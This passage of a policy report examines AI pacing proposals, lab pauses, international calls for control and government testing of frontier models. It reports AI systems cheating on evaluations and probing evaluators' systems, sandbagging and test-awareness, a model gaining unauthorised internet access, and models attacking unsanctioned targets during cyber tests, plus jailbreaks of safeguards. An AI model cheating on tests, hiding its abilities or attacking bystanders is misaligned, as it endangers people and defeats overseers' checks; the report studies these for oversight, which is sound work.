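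The November plan turns this into five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, as well as at release.
- Government testers or licensed outsiders would test the models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
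- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above certain levels of capability, the law would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but his fifth principle would stop a company from training a particular model until the company's safety work caught up. That is a small conditional moratorium, which a strict regulator could greatly expand.

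The most original part is the waiting period, a span of 60 to 90 days in which the new model may not do any work that makes future frontier models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially. This rule avoids having to decide which tasks are dangerous. Amodei, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from a model tidying up training data to one designing its successor without human intervention or understanding. A law against the whole spectrum would ban work that companies have done for years, and a law against only the far end might apply too late.

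The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because the company could continue its research with older models. For example, if a new model would double the speed of research, then in a 90-day wait the company would do work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so it would lose 45 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the company would lose 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI is a modest help and much more as AI takes over the research, which is a sensible property.

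Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capabilities research, although staff can use it for safety and security work. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumes that six more generations of models separate us from a system nobody can stop, and that no progress happens during each wait. Even on these generous assumptions, Anthropic's rule would gain only 84 days. The legal wait Amodei recommends would gain 12 to 18 months, about the lower end of the year or two he hoped for in September. If each model doubled the speed of research, as in the example above, that gain would shrink to six to nine months. The initial waiting period is probably too short for Amodei's own purpose unless the agency extends it or the other four principles contribute much toward that purpose.

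### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has already paused some of its work several times. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack in July forced the company to pause model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

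OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company therefore applied at least some of what it learned, and a regulator could one day use the cutoff system too.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two and survive. OpenAI's September pause did no obvious damage to its standing, since it released its large collection of AI-produced mathematics in October. But the pauses provide very little evidence about a six-month stop. Parekh reports Amodei saying that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company would seldom lose its place by pausing for 11 days but could easily lose it by pausing for six months.

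OpenAI also chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "critical". The company has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls. By late July, it had not confirmed whether the incident met the definition. A written trigger for a pause is much less useful if the company that wants to continue also decides whether it has been met.

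Anthropic's recent delay was different because no accident prompted it. The company postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but there was no obvious sign that investors objected to the delay.

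### The heads of state's call

On 21 September 2026, during the annual UN meeting in New York, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement. It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but nobody signed for the United States, China or Britain.

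They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

That last phrase gives the statement a trigger for a meeting, at which governments could agree to slow development or could agree on nothing. It would still be useful to settle in advance who attends and which threshold prompts the meeting, since a crisis is a bad time to negotiate either. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders urged "binding safety measures". The signatories do ask for mandatory testing in the text, but they made no binding commitments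 themselves.

In the same week, the heads of major AI companies appealed to the UN to set controls on the technology they were building, according to ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026). Speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

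### The answer from Washington

The White House in effect replied a week later, on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing event, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

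The accord may do more than that summary suggests. Amodei would like it to go further, but he writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration's position on China is also mixed. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes Trump turning down appeals for cooperation, while Amodei applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

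Amodei's November plan fared badly with the administration. David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to get rules written for its own benefit. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the plan's prospects in Congress could improve in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses. Trump could still veto a bill.

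### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027, and Andy Burnham wants its members to agree the Manchester Compact. The version the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November contains no power to slow or stop AI development.

Only the first of the announcement's four guardrails, that people can "step in" when AI goes wrong, could be read broadly enough to cover a halt, and a developer could satisfy it by switching off a faulty product. Under the third, independent experts "can check" how developers manage the risks, but nobody has the right to refuse permission if the experts find problems. The announcement mentions no capability threshold, waiting period or penalty.

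Amodei wants governments to have more power over his company than Burnham has asked for. His plan would let testers block internal training, while the Compact as it stands would only let them report their findings. The leaders' call in September was also more specific, since it at least tied a threshold to a meeting.

The Compact's advantage is its forum, the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Neither country signed the September call. Burnham may have kept the guardrails general so that both countries could accept them. AISI could still include a threshold in the international standards it is due to propose. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so a power to stop development would need a treaty or national legislation.

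### Could the laboratories slow down by themselves?

If Amodei believes a wait of 60 to 90 days is necessary, Anthropic could start one tomorrow. Häggström argues that the company should go further. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), and thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down slightly when he ought to stop the car.

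The usual reply is that a company that stops alone falls behind less cautious rivals. This is a serious argument against stopping permanently, since the rivals would presumably continue and the most worried company would lose its influence over them. Amodei adds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

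The reply is less convincing as a defence of doing very little. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can wait more than 14 days, at least once. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the company's wait and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. That plausible explanation supports the case for a law, because even a company whose chief executive asks for a longer wait won't adopt one alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, suggested a middle course when he signed the employees' letter. He wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. But Amodei warns in his September essay that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

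### Would the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Sacks's charge is easy to make because the people proposing the rules run the companies that the rules would govern. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agree on independent testing and on an American-led body that could limit access to dangerous systems. Their companies would find such a body easier to deal with than a new competitor would.

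They answer that the rules would apply only at the frontier. Hassabis would exempt models from start-ups and universities that fall below the threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* describes this exemption as a way of sidestepping the accusation. Amodei opposes using a federal law to override stricter state laws in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have obeyed the law. A company that only wanted to escape regulation and lawsuits would be unlikely to propose either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz harshly criticizes much of the plan in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) but strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

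The waiting period would probably disadvantage the leader most. A company in second place could keep using its best permitted model while the leader's new one went unused for two or three months.

Sacks has a better case on two other points. First, Hassabis's body would get most of its money from the companies it tests, and at first it would consult them in developing the tests. Second, Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That benefit to developers is a good reason to let people outside the industry set the thresholds and pay for the testing, though it doesn't mean that the danger is imaginary or the rules are useless.

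### Would the triggers come too late?

An agreed condition for slowing development helps only if someone notices in time that it has been met. Anthropic's June trigger, models beginning to build their successors, could be hard to detect. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems, while people still chose the goals. Anthropic then examined 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. In 64% of cases its best model suggested a better step than the researcher had taken, up from 51% for its best model five months earlier. The sample included only human mistakes, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, so the result does not show that the model has better judgement overall. But the trend is towards the trigger, and no single figure would show when a model had begun to build its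 successor.

AISI's directors gave Burnham a similar warning in November, writing that clear evidence might arrive only after the process had started. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them. If so, a slowdown that requires governments to recognise the danger, call a meeting and agree on terms will probably begin too late.

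Defenders of conditional plans can reply that a trigger doesn't have to be a sign of danger. Amodei's waiting period would start whenever a company trained a significantly more capable model, even if no one had seen it misbehave. Someone would still have to define "significantly", and a company could try to stay under the limit by making many small improvements. But defining the term is much easier than determining whether recursive self-improvement has begun, and a regulator could err on the side of caution by setting the limit low.

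An automatic wait still begins after training, by which point the new model could escape or reach people who would misuse it. Only Amodei's rules on training and the AI Futures Project's general slowdown would take effect earlier. Some critics, including Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, think only a full halt would be enough. They could still support much of the preparatory work, because a government imposing a moratorium would also need inspectors inside the companies, agreed measures of capability and a legal power to stop a training run.

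## Can testing warn governments in time?

Ministers who would rather test models than halt development need warnings early enough to act on. Amodei's waiting period also depends on such warnings, because someone has to measure whether a new model is much more capable than the last one. The worked comparison of policies used an invented figure of 60% for the chance that tests would produce a timely warning. The results that AISI and CAISI have published since late 2025 show which dangers testers tend to catch early and which they could miss, but they don't supply a better figure.

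### From a threat to a score

Testers start with a harm, such as a small group deliberately causing a pandemic, and work back to the abilities a model would need to help cause it. Someone trying to grow a virus needs background knowledge, a written laboratory procedure (a protocol) and advice when an experiment fails. Testers can test a model on each of these separately.

The AI Security Institute uses both cheap, broad tests and expensive, more realistic ones. The cheapest are question sets that software grades automatically. Longer tasks include writing a whole protocol. In agent tasks, the model acts by itself in a simulated environment, such as a cyber range (a network of computers that imitates a possible target). Human uplift studies are slower still. One group attempts a task with an AI model and another with only the internet, and the difference in their results shows how much the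 model adds, which a high score on a question set can't show. The methods for these studies are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft of American guidance, is open for comment until 22 February.

A score is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. AISI gave its biology questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38%. Without that baseline, a model's score of 50% would look mediocre, even though it beats the experts' score. For hacking, AISI sorts tasks by the experience a person would need: one to three years for an apprentice, three to ten for a practitioner and at least ten for an expert. Its experts also estimate, rather than measure, how long each task would take a person, so trends in "task length" are less exact than they look.

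Testers then have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. A model can do more if it is allowed to write more text, measured in tokens (fragments of words), and if it has a better scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and break a job into parts. AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens as with a basic one to reach the same success rate. So whether a model can hack a bank, for example, depends on how much money and skill the attacker has.

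Models also respond differently each time, so AISI usually runs every task ten times and averages the results. It reports a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Chance could then easily produce a 5-point gap between two models, but almost certainly not a 20-point gap.

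AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. That is sensible, but it means outsiders have to take some of the results on trust.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the threat of an attacker who already has access to a company's network and tells a model to take over that network.

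AISI began with short "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

But each challenge tests only one skill, and a real attack involves dozens of steps. So AISI had built a range called The Last Ones, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model finished the range in three of them and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when the tokens ran out, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

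Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which covers the computers that run industrial machinery. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly reached the industrial part.

AISI published a narrow conclusion, that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The range had no defenders, few of the usual defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-protected company. The model's three successes in ten attempts show that it can succeed, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%.

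AISI was right to be cautious about Cooling Tower. The claim that no model could solve that range held for about a month. In mid-May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved it in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The Mythos results continued a pattern that AISI had described in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report gives pooled results and doesn't name the models.

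| Area | What AISI measured | Earlier result | Latest result in the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Biology | Score on more than 280 open-ended questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts in 2022 | About 60% above them |
| Laboratory work | Advice on experiments that have gone wrong | Below experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above them |
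| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Self-replication | Success on 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to defeat a model's refusals on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over seven hours, for a model released six months later |

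The biology figures compare the models with experts, who scored only 38% on the questions. Scoring 60% higher than the experts means getting about 61% right, so the best models still got many answers wrong.

The uplift result is more useful to a government. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same ratio would mean about 54% of the AI group did. Writing a feasible protocol also doesn't show that someone could recover the virus, although AISI confirmed some protocols in a laboratory and found in internal studies that novices with AI could succeed at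 difficult laboratory tasks. The models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but struggled to design one from beginning to end.

The self-replication figure is limited evidence that a model could copy itself in the real world. To do so, it would have to obtain money and computing power, move its weights, start running and stay undetected. The best models did well at the early stages and poorly at the later ones, and AISI's tasks are easier than their real-world equivalents. Even with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, a model would get through all four only 13% of the time, though two years earlier the chance would have been practically zero.

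The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the increase in time needed to defeat safeguards as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That description is generous, because the figure comes from only two systems and one of the best-defended categories, and AISI found that some other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, publicly available attacks. In AISI's data, more capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for defeating the best-defended systems with universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many kinds of forbidden request, so seven hours of an expert's time may already overstate the effort an attack requires.

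### The harder tests of 2026

In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. This finding is useful to governments debating how quickly a rival would overtake them during a pause, and it is harder to dismiss than a company's claim about its own lead.

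Meanwhile, AISI was building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones had contained a deliberate way in, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a business network without one. A model would have to find a weakness the designers had left by accident.

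*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models built or repaired their own tools along the way, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

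This result may not show what a criminal could do tomorrow, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public version has. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error is a particular problem because Zero Energy was meant to have no easy way in. The result still looks like a large advance on April, when the best model was beating a much weaker network three times in ten.

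### What tests have caught

Testing has given governments early warning about AI hacking. AISI first saw a model succeed at an expert-level hacking task in April 2025, a year before any model completed an entire simulated attack. Anyone who read the Trends Report that December knew that hacking ability was rising fast, even if they thought models would never become dangerous.

Testers have also found specific problems before release. AISI tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack, using other AI models to simulate the entire scenario so that nothing it did could reach a real person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. This result bears much more directly on loss of control than a hacking score does,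 because it shows how the model tends to behave. AISI's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra supported OpenAI's judgement that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy, so a government no longer has to take OpenAI's word for it.

Mythos Preview is probably the best example of a warning that gave people time to prepare. Anthropic decided that the model was too dangerous for general release and started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* sets out the sceptics' reply, that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that the tests were wrong. AISI had never claimed that the models could defeat well-defended companies, and benchmark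 scores don't measure safeguards, the work of defenders or how few people want to cause a catastrophe.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

A failed attempt proves little, which is one reason AISI won't certify models as safe. Part of the problem is luck. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack, ten test runs will all fail about 60% of the time, but a criminal who tries 100 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. Ten straight failures rule out only success rates above roughly 26%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 straight failures. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, that would be about $130,000 for one model on one range, which AISI could afford, so money could largely solve this part of the problem.

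Running a test more times doesn't help if the testers' methods don't bring out a model's full ability. AISI says in the Trends Report that it may be underestimating the most that models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use as much computation as it could and doesn't always build a special scaffold. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can do all three, and can keep trying for years after the evaluation. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on a standard software benchmark by almost 40% compared with the best model using a minimal scaffold. A government that had tested models only with a minimal scaffold would have greatly underestimated what users could already do.

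Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is, because models sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, and reports that every model AISI checked tried this some of the time. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking them is not a reliable check. In one case, a model given a task that was accidentally impossible tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and triggered a security alert, but did no damage.

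Cheating by the model badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's staff read through transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and believe that no successful cheating has affected their published figures. But this takes time, and AISI fears that evaluators under pressure to keep up with releases won't be able to check carefully enough.

### Four days of testing, five months of building

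AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. According to Constantin, OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before 2 December, which would leave only about a week between the last test and the launch. The public learned the results on 1 December. Officials may well have heard earlier, but even they had only days before the launch to decide whether the results should change anything. The test also could not have prevented harm from any earlier internal use of the model.

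The tests go out of date quickly. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, about as long as models' hacking ability now takes to double, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. A range can't show which strong models are more dangerous if they all beat it, and it gives little warning if every model fails. If officials had watched only how often models solved Zero Energy, they would have seen the rate jump from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Counting the steps a model completes, as AISI did with The Last Ones, gives a more gradual signal, so governments that want early warnings should prefer it.

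Trends can give earlier warnings than any single test, but they can be hard to estimate. AISI first said that AI hacking ability was doubling in at most eight months, and soon had to cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 outpaced even the revised estimate, and that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

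In mid-2025 the best models could complete hacking tasks of a little over an hour about half the time. By a rough calculation, they would reach 20-hour tasks in about spring 2028 if that length doubled every eight months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. In May 2026 the newer Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, which AISI rates at 20 hours, in more than half of its attempts. The comparison is imperfect because The Last Ones is a different kind of test from the tasks behind the trend, and AISI has found that raising the limit on computation changes the apparent rate of progress. Still, the Trends Report was right that capabilities were growing but underestimated how fast, and a minister who had allowed two years for a response in December 2025 would have been surprised within six months.

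### Testing how a model behaves

Most of these results are about what a model can do when someone tells it to. It is harder to find out whether a model would do something harmful without being told, and the case for a moratorium on superintelligence depends more on that question.

A model could hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI used an automated monitor to look for this in more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests, and found no model that wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The absence of written intentions is mildly reassuring for the models of 2025, but the monitor could only catch a model that wrote its intention down. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make such monitoring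 possible are now weakening.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In AISI's December 2026 results, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. This is less of a problem for hacking scores, because a model that completes an attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the setting.

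METR, which is outside the government, reached a similar conclusion in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Every other test shows capability rising. If METR is right, the main reason to believe the risk is low will therefore disappear, and nobody yet has a reliable test to replace it.

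### The incidents of July 2026

The clearest evidence about how models behave came from tests that went wrong. In July, agents at AISI and OpenAI attacked real targets. AISI also cites incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models acted against outsiders, though developers had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

AISI found misbehavior in 10 of 122 runs, across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that its Mythos 5 model misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, about one in five. If those runs are part of AISI's 122, the other models together misbehaved in only one of 79. In that case, the 8% average hid a large difference between models, which is an argument for testing each new model separately instead of relying on its predecessor's record. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm but still calls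 it serious.

No test had been designed to detect this behaviour. AISI was measuring how well models could hack and learned by accident that one of them would also target bystanders. To its credit, AISI published the incident within a week of discovering it and then studied the behaviour deliberately. The same concern led to the simulated test of GPT-6 Astra in September, which checked for the behaviour before release, about two months after the July accident.

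*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why it had happened. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

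A developer whose model misbehaves in a simulation can tell a government that the model knew nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat the misbehaviour as important evidence, because a model that mistakes the real world for a test may misbehave there too.

AISI has since rebuilt much of its security, sandboxing and monitoring, and no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. This makes the tests safer, but it may also make them a little less informative, since a real attacker will leave the models connected to the internet.

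## Can institutes without legal powers act on what they find?

Suppose AISI's red team finds, ten days before a launch, that a new model will coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The team tells the developer, and AISI can also warn ministers and allied governments. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, dispute the finding or launch on schedule, and no British minister can order it to wait. The public may hear nothing until after the launch, as happened with AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra.

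MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. They warn that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety. The ten gaps they list in Britain's framework include the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

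Developers sometimes delay models without being ordered to. Sky News reported in September that OpenAI had delayed parts of its latest model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. But its agents had just attacked another company in public, and OpenAI decided for itself when the protections were good enough. A private warning from a government tester puts much less pressure on a company, especially if it thinks the tester is wrong.

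### Which models AISI has been able to test

The voluntary system had gaps from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the companies' agreement at Bletchley to allow it. Wired-Gov quotes the committee asking the next government to publicly name any developer that refused access. Ministers could do that without a new law, but it would only influence companies that care about their reputation in Britain.

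Access then improved. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described working voluntarily with AISI and CAISI on the companies' safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* links this work to an earlier AISI update on developers giving testers deep access to their systems. AISI also helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the weeks before its June 2026 launch.

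On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. The Financial Times reported the following week that the company had declined to give AISI the model before release, although similar American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the claim that this was the first major model withheld from AISI before launch. That seems to conflict with the committee's finding in 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the safer claim that it was the first Anthropic model withheld. ITPro adds that this version had relaxed safeguards, which made an independent check more valuable than usual.

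Anthropic gave no public reason at the time for keeping its latest Claude model from UK pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision worried officials in Whitehall and at AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

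Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic had already mentioned, when it announced Mythos 5.1, that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access.

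So Anthropic was probably doing what the US government wanted, not avoiding British testers, though neither side had confirmed that about Mythos 5.1 by late September. The official's description of the policy also doesn't easily explain AISI's early access to Fable 5, unless American agencies had seen that model first.

The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026). AISI tested pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2 that autumn, so access did resume. The interruption is usually given as 17 days, counted from Politico's report, but it lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. That is longer than AISI typically has to test a model before launch.

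### How Washington switched off two models

The American government showed in June 2026 that a state can stop a model within hours, even without a law on AI. President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing on 2 June, and Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the following week.

- **12 June:** At 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. No foreign national could use either model without a licence, and that included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.
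- **26 June:** Anthropic said that the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies.
- **30 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the first letter.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide.

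Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says this case was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

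It is doubtful that letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. Someone in Paris who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and has said that the mere possibility of access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers. The essay treats that argument as a stretch. It also notes a mismatch in Commerce's letter, which relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but restricted foreigners from every country.

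Rozenshtein thought the government plausibly had the authority, at least over the weights and perhaps over answers that would help an attacker. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the question unsettled.

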